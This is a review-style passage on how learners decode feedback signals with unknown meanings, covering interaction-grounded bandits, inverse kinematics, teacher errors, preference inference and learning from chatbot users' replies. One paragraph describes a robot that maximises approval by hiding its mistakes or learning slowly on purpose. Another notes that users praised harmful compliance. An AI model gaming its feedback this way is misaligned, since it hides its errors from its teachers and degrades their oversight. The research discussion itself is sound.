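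The researchers also simulated the number-guessing computer. A program based on real functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data, which track blood flow in the brain, generated the activity of someone imagining a 7, 8 or 9, seeing the computer's guess and judging it. The signal was a weighted average of the seeing and judging responses. After 666 simulated trials, the action-inclusive method guessed 89% of the numbers correctly with 1% noise and 64% with 10% noise, while the original method stayed at chance level (about 33%). Nobody used the system live, and the researchers chose how to mix the two responses, so the test shows that the method can separate such a mixture if real brain signals behave this way.

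### Searching for a decoder that makes the signals independent

Hu and colleagues keep the original assumption but search for the decoder that makes it as close to true as possible, rather than relying on the assumption to cancel the decoder's mistakes.

Their measure is mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. If $R_\psi$ is the reward according to decoder $\psi$, the learner minimises

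$$I(Y;\, X, A \mid R_\psi) \;-\; \beta\, I(X, A;\, R_\psi)$$

In the original digit experiment, a good decoder sorts the feedback pictures into 1s and 0s. Within each group, the variation in handwriting is unrelated to the learner's guess or the digit it saw, so the first term is zero. A decoder that sorted the pictures by slant would leave 1s and 0s in both groups. Within each group, the pictures would still indicate whether the guess matched the digit, so the first term would be positive. The second term favours decoders whose output is related to the context and the action, as a reward should be.

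For a decoder that sees only the signal, the two terms favour the same solution, so the weight $\beta$ should make no difference in theory. In practice, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 10 in the tests without noise increased accuracy from 55.7% to 81.6%. The benefit must therefore come from the way the networks train.

Reversing the decoder leaves both terms unchanged, so the method can't detect a label swap by itself. The learner makes the same check as before and keeps whichever of the two decoders implies that random guessing succeeds less than 50% of the time.

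The method handled the four kinds of noisy feedback much better than E2G did, even though most of them break the independence assumption. Each range in the table spans the average accuracies for the four kinds.

| Share of noisy signals | E2G | Information-based method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% |
| 10% | 15–25% | 65–74% |
| 20% | 15–21% | 63–69% |
| 30% | 16–25% | 43–58% |

The method tolerates some signals that break the assumption, but its performance declines as they become more common. It isn't a substitute for the action-inclusive version when every signal contains the action. The comparison may also make the method look better than it is if E2G's training failed, which seems likely.

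Training is also less reliable. Mutual information between images is hard to measure, so two more networks estimate it while the decoder adjusts to their estimates. With 10% noise, results typically varied by 10 to 16 percentage points between runs. One possible way to handle signals that depend on the context and the action is to give the decoder both along with the signal, but this lowered accuracy from 82% to 63% even without noise.

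### Guessing the action from the reaction

The personalised version assumes that different people may react differently, but that each person reacts the same way to every success, whatever the action. For example, a woman who sighs when she is pleased will sigh at both a good film and a good song. The learner can't infer from her sighs what a sigh means from anyone else, so it has to interpret them without comparing people.

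Maghakian and colleagues do this with inverse kinematics, a term from robotics for working out which movement a robot made from where its hand ended up. Here the learner uses the context and the signal that followed its action to work out which action it took. It recorded its own actions, so it can train an ordinary classifier with them as the correct answers.

This reveals the reward because the signal depends on the action only through the reward. If a particular person's sigh makes one action more likely than another, it can only be because the two actions succeed at different rates.

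Suppose five actions have success rates of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for this woman. The learner tries each one 100 times in random order.

| Action | Successes | Failures | Share of all successes | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Each of the other four | 10 | 90 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Total | 130 | 370 | | |

If she sighs after every success and laughs after every failure, the learner records 130 sighs and 370 laughs. A well-trained classifier would give the first action a probability of 90/130, or 0.69, after a sigh, and 10/370, or 0.03, after a laugh. With $K$ actions chosen equally often, and $f(x,a)$ as the success rate of action $a$ in context $x$, the general formula is

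$$P(a \mid x, y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{f(x,a)}{\sum_{a'} f(x,a')} & \text{if } y \text{ follows a success} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1 - f(x,a)}{K - \sum_{a'} f(x,a')} & \text{if } y \text{ follows a failure} \end{cases}$$

This is Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities. The denominators are the sum of the five success rates, 1.3, and the sum of the five failure rates, 3.7.

The learner still has to decide which signal means success. In the example, sighs point strongly to one action, while laughs are spread over the other four. If most actions fail, the signal that points to a single action must mean success. The assumption that most actions fail is the sparsity condition, which requires the success rates to add up to less than $K/2$ in every context.

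Another woman might like the last four actions and dislike only the first, with success rates of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. If she laughs when she is pleased and sighs when she is not, the learner would record the same sighs and laughs after the same actions, and would wrongly conclude that she likes the first action. The learner can therefore swap the labels for one person and not another, so the condition has to hold for each person. The original method needed random actions to fail often enough on average, but here the learner can misread one person who is easy to please even if everyone else is fussy.

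Maghakian and colleagues use a threshold to turn these probabilities into rewards. If more than half of random actions fail, learning that an action failed can at most double its probability. So if the signal more than doubles the probability of the action the learner took, the action must have succeeded. With five actions, the threshold is 0.4. If the learner takes the first action and hears a sigh, that action's probability is above 0.4, so the learner records a reward of 1. An ordinary contextual bandit algorithm then learns from these inferred rewards.

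Both this method and its successor assume that a signal from a given person in a given context always has the same meaning. Someone who says "hm" after some successes and some failures breaks this assumption. The context also has to include enough information, such as a user number, to predict the person's habits.

The researchers tested the idea on a public classification dataset by adding 100 simulated users and 100 words. Half the words were "good" and half "bad", but half the users used them with the opposite meanings. The learner was given the users' identities but no information about the words. It separated both the users and the words cleanly into their two groups.

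### Indifference and dislike

With real recommendations, unlike in this simulation, a learner that recognises only success and failure can mistake a dislike for a success. People ignore most of what they see online, so dislikes are about as rare as likes, and observing either makes particular items much more probable. In another simulation, with satisfied, indifferent and dissatisfied users, such a learner alternated between pleasing users and annoying them.

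Maghakian and colleagues therefore used three reward states, 1, 0 and −1, and gave the learner one signal with a known meaning, a click on "dislike", which is definitely negative. Inverse kinematics finds the reactions that differ from indifference, and the known signal helps the learner tell which of them are bad. The known signal doesn't have to be common. In the simulation, dissatisfied users clicked "dislike" only 20% of the time and otherwise skipped the item, and the learner still learned that skipping also meant dissatisfaction.

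They tested both versions on data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. The existing system's reward was a combination of signals that engineers had weighted by hand. The two-state learner increased dislikes by about 34% compared with that system. The three-state learner showed no clear difference. The paper's discussion says it outperformed the hand-weighted reward, but the 95% intervals for clicks, likes and dislikes are all compatible with no change. Matching the existing system without the engineers' weights is still useful. The three-state learner also did clearly better than one trained to maximise clicks, with fewer dislikes and slightly more clicks.

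The researchers could not check directly whether people were more satisfied, because these data included no measure of satisfaction apart from the signals. They could check this in a simulation based on Facebook posts from five American news outlets, with the "angry" reaction as the known negative signal. The three-state learner did about equally well for the readers of all five outlets. A learner that maximised comments left the readers of three outlets less satisfied. But the researchers had assigned each group's satisfaction themselves, using statistics about the posts.

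### A guarantee for personalised signals

The threshold rule works if the learner has the exact probabilities, but in practice it has only a classifier's estimates. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that small errors in these estimates can cause large errors in the rewards. They also gave the first efficient algorithm for personalised signals with a proven limit on its regret.

To set the threshold, the designer has to supply $\theta$, a success rate that the best action is sure to reach in every context, and $\alpha$, an upper limit on the sum of the actions' success rates. After a success, the best action has a probability of at least $\theta/\alpha$. After a failure, no action can have a probability above $1/(K-\alpha)$. In the five-action example, these limits are 0.69 and 0.27, so the two cases are far apart.

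A rule that gives a reward of 1 at probabilities of 0.69 or more and 0 below that would be correct if the probabilities were exact. But if the classifier's estimate after a sigh were 0.67, the reward would drop from 1 to 0. Zhang and colleagues replace the step with a ramp. In the example, the reward is 0 up to a probability of 0.48, halfway between the two limits, and then rises steadily to 1 at 0.69. An estimate of 0.67 gives a reward of 0.89. The ramp is a Lipschitz function, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

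The inferred reward is often too low. When the second action succeeds, the woman sighs, but after a sigh the learner assigns that action a probability of only 0.08, so it records a failure. The learner still chooses the best action in the end, because it infers the correct success rate for that action, 0.9, and rates that are too low for the others.

The regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, as it does for E2G, so allowing for personal signals doesn't worsen the rate. But the limit increases as the ramp gets steeper. Halving the gap between the two probabilities multiplies it by about 1.6.

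Zhang and colleagues tested the method by changing the feedback in the digit task. After a right guess, the learner saw a picture of the digit one higher than the digit in the context picture, and after a wrong guess, it saw the digit one lower. A 5 therefore meant "right" if the context picture showed a 4 and "wrong" if it showed a 6. The learner had 60,000 rounds.

| Algorithm | Accuracy with a hard threshold | Accuracy with a ramp |
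|---|---|---|
| Explores at random, then follows a fixed policy | 72.6% ± 1.5 | 75.9% ± 4.9 |
| Keeps learning while it acts | 89.4% ± 4.0 | 90.3% ± 3.7 |

The second algorithm learned the task well. There were only four runs, and the ramp's advantage is small compared with the variation between them, so the proof is the main reason to prefer the ramp.

A second test used 20,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. For each question, a large language model wrote one good answer and a much smaller one wrote four bad ones. A language model, instructed to sound satisfied or unsatisfied, wrote the user's reaction. The learner used 10,000 questions to learn to interpret the reactions and the rest to learn to choose answers, and its choices improved steadily. But the same model wrote every reaction, so the test hardly covered differences in how people react.

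### Several steps before the reaction

The 2026 algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, in which the person reacts only after several steps, also uses inverse kinematics. The signal can depend on the reward, the context and the last state, so each last state has its own decoder. The algorithm assumes that the signal does not also depend on the last action or on how the learner reached that state. This assumption would fail if a user were still annoyed by an earlier question when the final answer turned out to be right.

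Once the learner can reach an end state, it takes random actions there and trains the classifier. It ignores end states it can rarely reach, because they contribute little to the total reward.

In end states where all actions are equally good or bad, the classifier can do no better than give each of five actions a probability of 0.2. This makes such states easy to recognise, but the learner cannot tell whether the actions always fail or always succeed, because the probability is 0.2 in both cases.

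The difference matters because the learner has to decide which state to aim for. Suppose it can steer towards a state where the best action succeeds 90% of the time or one where all actions are equally likely to succeed. The second state is better if its actions always succeed and worse if they always fail, but the reactions are consistent with both. The algorithm therefore uses a value chosen by the designer when the probabilities are nearly equal, such as 0 for a chatbot that can only answer "I don't know". It gradually switches to the ramp as the probabilities move further apart.

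The extra exploration makes the limit on regret grow as $T^{3/4}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$. Under these limits, the multi-step learner needs 10,000 times as many rounds to cut its average loss per round to a tenth, compared with 1,000 times for a single step. Nobody has shown that $T^{3/4}$ is the best possible.

The first test was an artificial problem with three steps and five actions. At each of the first two steps, the first action kept the learner on a good path 90% of the time, and the other four did so 10% of the time. At the end of the good path, the success rates were 0.9 and 0.1, as in the earlier example. The bad path always ended in failure. The signal equaled the reward in 70% of episodes, and a different context reversed it in the other 30%.

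The best possible policy succeeds in $0.9^3$, or 72.9%, of episodes. Over 40,000 episodes, the learner's average reward rose to about 0.70. The inferred reward was slightly below the true one, as the theory predicts, but the difference disappeared as the policy improved.

The decoder evidently handled the reversed signals, but the task was easier than it looks. The first action was best in both contexts and most signals were not reversed, so a learner that ignored the context and took every 1 as a success would also have found the best policy. A harder test would give the two contexts different best actions.

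The second test used about 3,700 requests to book a restaurant or a film. The learner chose one of three questions to ask the user, then one of five bookings. The requests and the correct questions and bookings came from existing dialogue datasets. A language model wrote everything else, including the wrong questions and bookings, the user's answers and the final reaction. The average reward rose to 0.95, where 1 would mean a correct booking every time.

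Zhang and colleagues simplified the algorithm for this test. Each dialogue is a different state, so the learner could not feasibly learn how to reach every end state. Instead, it made random choices for the first 500 requests and trained its classifier on those. The result therefore supports inverse kinematics in a realistic setting more than it supports the full algorithm with its guarantee. The classifier also started from the same pretrained language model that had written the users' reactions, so it had a great deal of information about what those reactions meant before the first booking.

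## What happens when the teacher errs, adapts or follows another convention?

The methods described so far assume that the teacher makes only occasional, random mistakes, wants one thing at a time, and never changes what a signal means. They also assume that the learner correctly identifies what the teacher is commenting on. People don't reliably meet any of these assumptions. Some violations only slow the learner down, while others lead it to a wrong answer and give it no way to detect the error.

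### Random mistakes and habits

A teacher who occasionally misjudges a move slows learning but does not mislead the learner in the long run. If the teacher gives the wrong label with the same probability $\alpha$ for every move, the signals after good and bad moves become more alike, and the learner needs roughly $1/(1-2\alpha)^2$ times as many signals. That is about 1.6 times as many if 10% of the labels are wrong and about six times if 30% are, while at 50% the signals carry no information.

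Errors that come from a teacher's habits are worse than random ones. Suppose the target is the top-right corner of the five-by-five grid, and the teacher likes the cursor to reach the right-hand column before it goes up. The teacher then judges every step up in the first four columns "incorrect", although the protocol makes those steps correct. Only 16 of the 80 moves between squares get a wrong label, but they are always the same 16. While the cursor stays in those four columns, this teacher would give the same signals for any target in the right-hand column, so no number of those signals can show which row the target is in.

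The learner may also settle on the wrong corner. If the cursor has gone up more often than down, the bottom-right corner explains more of the labels than the top-right one, because every step up would be incorrect if the target were bottom-right. Assuming a 10% error rate does not prevent this, because the learner treats the mistakes as independent and counts each further step up as new evidence for the wrong corner.

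Some misleading signals are deliberate. In *A social learning formalism for learners*, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014) cite a study in which people sometimes rewarded a robot for bad results to encourage it. They did this less when the researchers gave them a separate button for encouragement.

### A change of target

If the teacher changes the target from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner after 50 of 100 moves, every label for a step between squares reverses. Whichever of the two targets the learner assumes, half of the history has the wrong labels, and the decoder can't separate the two kinds of signal. Changing the target to a neighbouring square reverses only one label in eight, so the learner may miss the change and accept the old target.

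Iturrate and colleagues likewise expect the damage to depend on the distance between the targets and the number of switches. They warn that the time needed to reach a decision could grow exponentially, and that a learner that does reach one could carry many wrong labels into the next task.

They suggest modelling two possible targets instead of one, but did not test this. A full version would take a lot of computation. With 25 squares and 100 moves, there are 600 ordered pairs of targets and 99 points at which the teacher could have switched. That makes 59,400 hypotheses, each with its own labels and decoders. A reset button would take much less computation, but it would be a signal with a known meaning.

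### When the true task is not on the list

If the true task is missing from the list, a wrong one can still score far enough ahead of the others for the learner to accept it.

Suppose the teacher wants the cursor to reach square 6 in the corridor of seven squares, but the learner's list of possible targets contains only squares 3 and 7. The cursor goes from one end to the other and back, making each of the 12 possible moves once. The teacher makes no mistakes, humming low for "correct" and high for "incorrect". To keep the arithmetic simple, the learner scores each hum by how common it is among the other hums with the same label, after adding one to each count to avoid zeros.

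| Target | On the list? | Hums labelled "correct" | Hums labelled "incorrect" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | 3 low, 3 high | 3 low, 3 high | 0.00004 |
| 7 | yes | 5 low, 1 high | 1 low, 5 high | 0.0007 |
| 6 | no | 6 low | 6 high | 0.16 |

Square 7 scores about 18 times as high as square 3. Its $W$, which the stopping rule uses, is 0.95. This is above the threshold of 0.9, so the learner accepts square 7. If square 6 had been on the list, it would have scored more than 200 times as high as square 7.

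Requiring a minimum accuracy would not reliably prevent this. The decoder for square 7 correctly predicts 10 of the 12 hums (83%) when each is left out of its training, which would be a good result with EEG. The location of the mistakes is a better clue, because random noise would scatter them over all the moves, but here they are always on the steps between squares 6 and 7. The stopping rules in the grid experiments don't use this pattern because they compare only total scores.

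A longer list of possible tasks is less likely to leave out the one being taught. Grizou writes that the doctoral work also produced methods for continuous state spaces and infinitely many tasks.

### When the teacher follows another protocol

A difference between the teacher's protocol and the learner's can easily go unnoticed, because two protocols may agree in one setting and not in another. On an open grid, every step that brings the cursor nearer to the target is also one of the best moves. If a wall is in the way, a step nearer may lead into a dead end. A teacher who judges progress would call that step correct, while one who judges whether it is among the best moves would call it incorrect.

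Assuming the wrong protocol can make the signals useless to the learner. Suppose the teacher in the corridor wants square 7 and plays a game of "warm" and "cold", humming low when the cursor lands on the target or next to it, and high otherwise. The learner still thinks that each hum depends on whether the last step was toward the target or away from it. The cursor goes from one end to the other and back. For each of the seven possible targets, the learner separates the hums that followed steps toward it from those that followed steps away. One group always has two low hums and four high, and the other has one low and five high. All seven targets therefore get the same score, however often the cursor repeats the trip. A learner with the right protocol would find that only square 7 fits.

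Cederborg and Oudeyer propose that the learner should also infer the protocol. In their main example, a teacher has a plus button and a minus button, both with a volume control. The teacher might be comparing the robot's last action with the best possible action, the best one they have seen so far, the previous seven actions or the previous two. Each possibility is an interpretation hypothesis that predicts different button presses. If the robot repeated a mediocre action several times, a teacher who compares it with the best possible action would keep giving the same rating, while one who compares it with the previous two would soon have no difference to report.

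Tasks the robot has already learned in another way are especially useful for working out what the teacher's signals mean. If the robot learned a task from demonstrations, it can check which rule explains the buttons the teacher pressed during those lessons, then apply that rule to new tasks.

Cederborg and Oudeyer also change what counts as success. A robot that tries to collect as many plus presses as possible could gain by hiding its mistakes, or by learning slowly if the teacher stops pressing once it has mastered the task. Cederborg and Oudeyer instead define success by what the teacher would want if the teacher understood everything relevant, such as that the robot's cleaning was keeping the neighbours awake. An experimenter can't measure this as a number, and the paper offers a way to describe the problem but doesn't test a solution.

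Grizou's thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, covers both feedback and guidance, and says that the methods extend to several hypotheses about the interaction frame, meaning the conventions that organise the exchange. In principle, the learner can label the history once for every combination of task and protocol. With 25 targets and two protocols, that is only 50 labellings. But each added protocol gives a wrong target another way to fit the signals, and if the learner allowed every possible protocol, every target would fit.

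### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, for machines that infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents the person's goals, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The machine observes only the behaviour, or policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

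Take someone who drinks coffee every morning. Four explanations fit equally well:

| How the person pursues goals | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| fairly sensibly, with some human biases | coffee, among other things |
| by doing the opposite of what would achieve them | to avoid coffee |
| not at all, because the behaviour is the same for any goals | nothing |
| by taking the largest immediate reward | to do exactly what they do in each situation |

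Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation also covers the new behaviour. Without further assumptions, a machine that tries to serve the person's goals could do at least half as badly as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not single out the sensible explanation, even though the other three look contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The explanations in the last two rows of the table add only a line or two to such a program. The sensible one needs more information because it also has to separate wants from biases, so a preference for short programs counts against it. The explanation in the second row is a kind of label swap. It only puts a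 minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, so it is about as simple as the sensible one.

This part of the argument is less firm than the proof that every reward function fits, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely.

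They conclude that the machine needs assumptions about people that it cannot learn from observation. In the grid experiments, the task list and the protocol provide such assumptions.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) examines how few assumptions might be enough. One example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A machine that treats every departure from good planning as random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. A machine that assumes the wrong bias, such as a preference for short-term rewards, might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

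They first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone does not rule out the reversed explanation, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine is given the person's goals in some of the tasks. The second option amounts to calibration.

The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning, then searched for the goals that would make the network produce the observed behaviour. They tested this method on simulated people with various biases, who moved around a grid with good and bad squares. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact planning algorithm, and the resulting loss in performance was far larger than the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues claim only that their assumptions avoid an obvious impossibility.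 Their work therefore suggests that modest assumptions might be enough in principle, but does not show that they are enough in practice. They recommend combining data with what psychologists know about human biases.

A known bias can even help a machine learn what a person prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever reward they prefer, so the machine can't infer their preference from their choice. An optimistic person takes the risk to get the reward they prefer, so the machine can infer which one it is if it knows the person is optimistic.

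### How people agree on signals

People can solve this kind of problem with each other, but they don't do it by keeping their signals fixed.

In *Bottom-Up Learning of Feedback in a Categorization Task*, by Griffiths, Nolfi and colleagues (2012), five tutors taught 20 learners in another room how to handle 16 on-screen objects from four categories. The tutors could communicate only through six symbols with no agreed meaning. According to a later summary by Vollmer, Grizou and colleagues (2014), in *Studying the Co-Construction of Interaction Protocols in Collaborative Tasks with Humans*, the tutors mostly used the symbols for "yes", "no" and concrete instructions such as "shake". Learners who ignored fewer signals did better. Tutors gave more negative feedback when learners failed more, though this may simply be because there were more mistakes to reject. The learners could also have solved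 the task by trial and error, so their success does not prove that they understood the symbols.

Vollmer and colleagues designed a task in which an architect had a picture of a structure made of toy blocks, and a builder in another room had 12 blocks but no picture. The architect watched the builder's table from above and had ten buttons to press. Each button made a symbol appear on the builder's screen, but the architect did not know what the symbols looked like. There was no score, and the game ended when the builder declared the structure finished.

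Thirteen of the 17 games succeeded, after an average of 18 minutes, although the participants had expected to fail. Architects also tried signals for colour, size and location, but the pairs mainly agreed on signals for "yes", "no" and "finished". The builder understood an average of 3.6 signals in successful games, compared with 1.3 in the others.

In one game, the architect changed the meanings of the buttons many times in the first four minutes, then pressed all ten at once to ask to start again. After that, the architect used one button for "yes" and one for "no", which the builder fully understood by the twelfth minute. In the nineteenth minute, the architect pressed all the buttons again, this time to say that the structure was finished, and the builder understood. A learner that assumes fixed meanings would have trained on four minutes of misleading signals, then treated the second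 press of all the buttons as another request to start again.

Some players also swapped "yes" and "no" when they noticed that their partner had understood them the other way round. This solves the problem if only one person switches, but if both switch at the same moment, they disagree again. Other players kept to their own convention even when it wasn't working.

The builder's behaviour seemed to matter as much as the architect's signals. Builders who settled on offering one block at a time succeeded in 13 of 14 games, while those who kept offering several at once without a clear plan failed in all three of theirs. After a single block, any signal probably means "yes" or "no", but after several blocks it could refer to any of them. The one failure among the 14 happened because the architect waited until the structure was almost complete before pointing out an early mistake with a new signal,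 which the builder took to mean "finished". These numbers are only suggestive, because this was a pilot study and six of the 17 games were second rounds between people who had already played together.

In 2022, Barde, Karch and colleagues turned this game into a problem for two artificial agents in *Learning to Guide and to be Guided in the Architect-Builder Problem*. The architect knows the goal but can only send messages, while the builder can act but receives no reward. They adapt in turns, so neither has to learn from a partner that is changing at the same time. The architect first learns to predict how the builder reacts to each message, then uses these predictions to guide it towards the goal. The builder then trains itself to repeat what it did under guidance. The pair learned to move blocks and build simple shapes, and could use the same messages for new tasks. People can't be made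 to stop adapting while their partner learns, so a method for human teachers has to cope with both sides adapting at once.

### Rewarding an interface for the control it gives

*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) uses the person's ability to adapt. The user sends commands, such as mouse movements or hand gestures, and an interface turns them into actions. The interface starts with random settings and has no list of tasks, no examples of what a command means and no feedback on its actions. The idea is that people give more consistent commands when an interface makes sense to them.

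The researchers score an interface by the mutual information between the user's command and the resulting change in the environment. If $x$ is the command, $s$ the state before it and $s'$ the state after it, the score is

$$I(x;\,(s,s')) = H(x) - H(x \mid s, s')$$

$H$ is entropy, so the score is high when the user gives varied commands and each has a recognisable effect. Suppose a user gives four commands equally often, whatever the state. If each moves a cursor in a different direction, the score is 2 bits. If two of them move it in the same direction, the score falls to 1.5 bits. If the user gives up and repeats one command, the score is zero.

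The interface tries one setting for ten attempts, estimates its score and uses the results so far to choose the next setting. In the main experiment, 12 people steered a cursor to targets with a mouse whose direction the interface had rotated by an unknown angle. Each person tried up to 30 settings. After less than half an hour, they reached the targets faster than with random rotations. The settings that scored higher also worked better for the users, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean the same order). People agreed that the system had improved over time, with an average rating of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for the random rotations. They did not feel significantly more in control.

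For some people, the interface ended up behaving much like an ordinary mouse, and for others, much like a fully inverted one. With the inverted version, users handled the label swap themselves, and several found it easy to do the opposite of what they normally did. Rotations of about 90 degrees were the hardest. The test was simple because the interface had to find only one angle, which a single movement towards a marked target would have revealed.

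A harder test used the video game Lunar Lander, in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The interface had to turn the distances between the thumb and the other four fingertips into engine commands, which meant finding eight numbers. After 200 attempts, Reddy, the only player, usually avoided crashing and sometimes landed.

It is less clear why the score favours interfaces that make sense to people. Reddy and colleagues derive it by adding the information that passes from the environment to the user, $H(x) - H(x \mid s)$, and the information that passes back, $H(x \mid s) - H(x \mid s, s')$. The term $H(x \mid s)$, which measures how erratic the commands are in a given situation, cancels out, leaving $H(x) - H(x \mid s, s')$. On a keyboard with scrambled keys, each key still types its own letter, so $H(x \mid s, s')$ is zero and the exact score is $H(x)$, however confused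 the typist is. A confused typist who hits the keys more evenly would raise the score. In the mouse experiment, the researchers estimated the score from little data with a briefly trained network, and regular commands may have been easier for it to predict. Confused users also got stuck at the edges of the screen, where different commands can have the same effect. Either could explain why the score worked in practice.

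The researchers also calculated the score for 540,000 time steps of recordings of people using existing interfaces. The score predicted how well people did in four of five settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. But for one version of Lunar Lander, they initially found a strong negative correlation. An assistant program in that version prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. This reduced the player's influence on the next moment but increased their influence on later ones, because the spacecraft was still flying.

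When Reddy and colleagues instead compared each command with the state at the end of the game, the correlation became positive. They learned this by checking against the true results, which the method is supposed to work without. For a new task, a designer would have to know in advance whether users want to control the next step or the final outcome.

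## Does a machine that understands language still face this problem?

A large language model can usually interpret a phrase like "no, the other one" because people use such phrases similarly throughout its training text. If the teacher replies in ordinary language, the learner starts with most of the decoder that the earlier methods had to build from nothing. But the replies often don't show whether the person was satisfied.

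### A model that rereads its own conversations

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, tested how far this head start goes. In their game, a person and a model see the same ten tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes. The person has 20 turns to get the model to select a secret set of three to five figures. Only the person can write messages, and only the model can select figures. The task was hard for the model, a small one called IDEFICS2-8B, because people may describe the same figure differently, for example as a "bat" or a "lowercase w". But feedback such as "good" or "try again" is easy to understand even without knowing which figure the person meant.

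After each round of about 330 games, a copy of the original model labelled every action positive or negative, based on the messages that followed it. The researchers then retrained the playing model on the positive actions. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%, compared with 100% for pairs of people. In the last round, the researchers brought back the original model, which won only 33% of its games, so the players' growing experience does not explain the improvement.

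Most of the labels were right, but they were far from perfect. When the decoder labelled an action positive, the player had been satisfied or neutral more than 90% of the time. Its other mistakes mostly discarded good examples, which did little harm. Versions that also trained on the negative labels did worse. Chen and colleagues explain that a negative label rules out only one of many possible actions and doesn't identify a better one.

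This is strong evidence that a learner can skip joint inference when people comment openly on what it has just done. But the researchers supplied part of the interaction protocol in their instructions to the decoder. They listed typical negative words, told it to count moving on to the next stage as positive, and told it to lean towards negative in doubtful cases. In this game, moving on is a fairly safe sign of approval, because a player can't win without getting a wrong selection corrected. It is less safe elsewhere. Chen and colleagues list switching to another task as a sign of failure and continuing to the next objective as a sign of success, but the two can look the same in a transcript.

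### What a reply leaves open

| What the user does next | If satisfied | If dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | wants to go further | found something missing |
| Rephrases the request | wants another version | thinks the answer missed the point |
| Changes the subject | has what they needed | has given up |
| Leaves | has what they needed | has given up |

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the users' messages in 109 real conversations with chatbots. They counted a question as negative feedback if it asked for information missing from the answer, but not if it merely continued the conversation. The difference depends on what the user expected the answer to contain, which the message may not reveal. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations as positive, negative or no feedback, their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where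 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels are the researchers' judgements, since nobody asked the users whether they had been satisfied.

GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, had more trouble. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged as feedback contained none. A newer model would probably do better, but it can't recover what the user left out.

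Context helps with some of these cases. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, a 2025 analysis of whole conversations, found that satisfaction depends on combinations of signals. It was lowest when a strong first answer was followed by erratic ones, and highest when a poor start came before a stable exchange. A decoder that judges each reply by itself would miss these patterns.

Silence is the hardest signal to interpret. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) treats quitting after a chatbot's message as a sign that the message was poor, though it calls this a coarse proxy. That is a reasonable guess for a chatbot that people talk to for company, but someone who only wanted a phone number would leave as soon as they had it. Chen and colleagues did not label the last action of each game, because no message followed it. In a game that the pair won,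 that action completed the set, so the method discarded an action known to have succeeded.

### Training on what users write

Liu and colleagues also tested whether users' complaints make good training material. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that had drawn negative feedback, once using only the request and once using the complaint as well. They then trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on sets of 20,000 rewritten conversations and scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer, more detailed ones.

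| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Including the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

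Praise poses a different problem because users in the LMSYS conversations often gave it after the model complied with a harmful request. A decoder that interprets this praise as satisfaction is correct, but the model shouldn't learn to do everything that satisfies users.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without positive and negative labels. Their method compares how probable each word of an answer was before and after the model sees the user's next message. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_i$ the $i$-th word or word fragment of the answer and $o$ the next message, the training signal is

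$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains that they wanted only one word. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words lower probability, so $A_i$ is negative for them and training makes them rarer.

Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% after training on 14,000 conversations that an earlier study had selected because they contained feedback. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the win rate rose to 50.7%, and the score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The method therefore tolerates uninformative replies, but the gains are small.

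When the user changed the subject, $A_i$ was close to zero and occasionally slightly positive. Under the model's prior, a change of subject therefore counts as neutral or mild approval, even when the user has given up.

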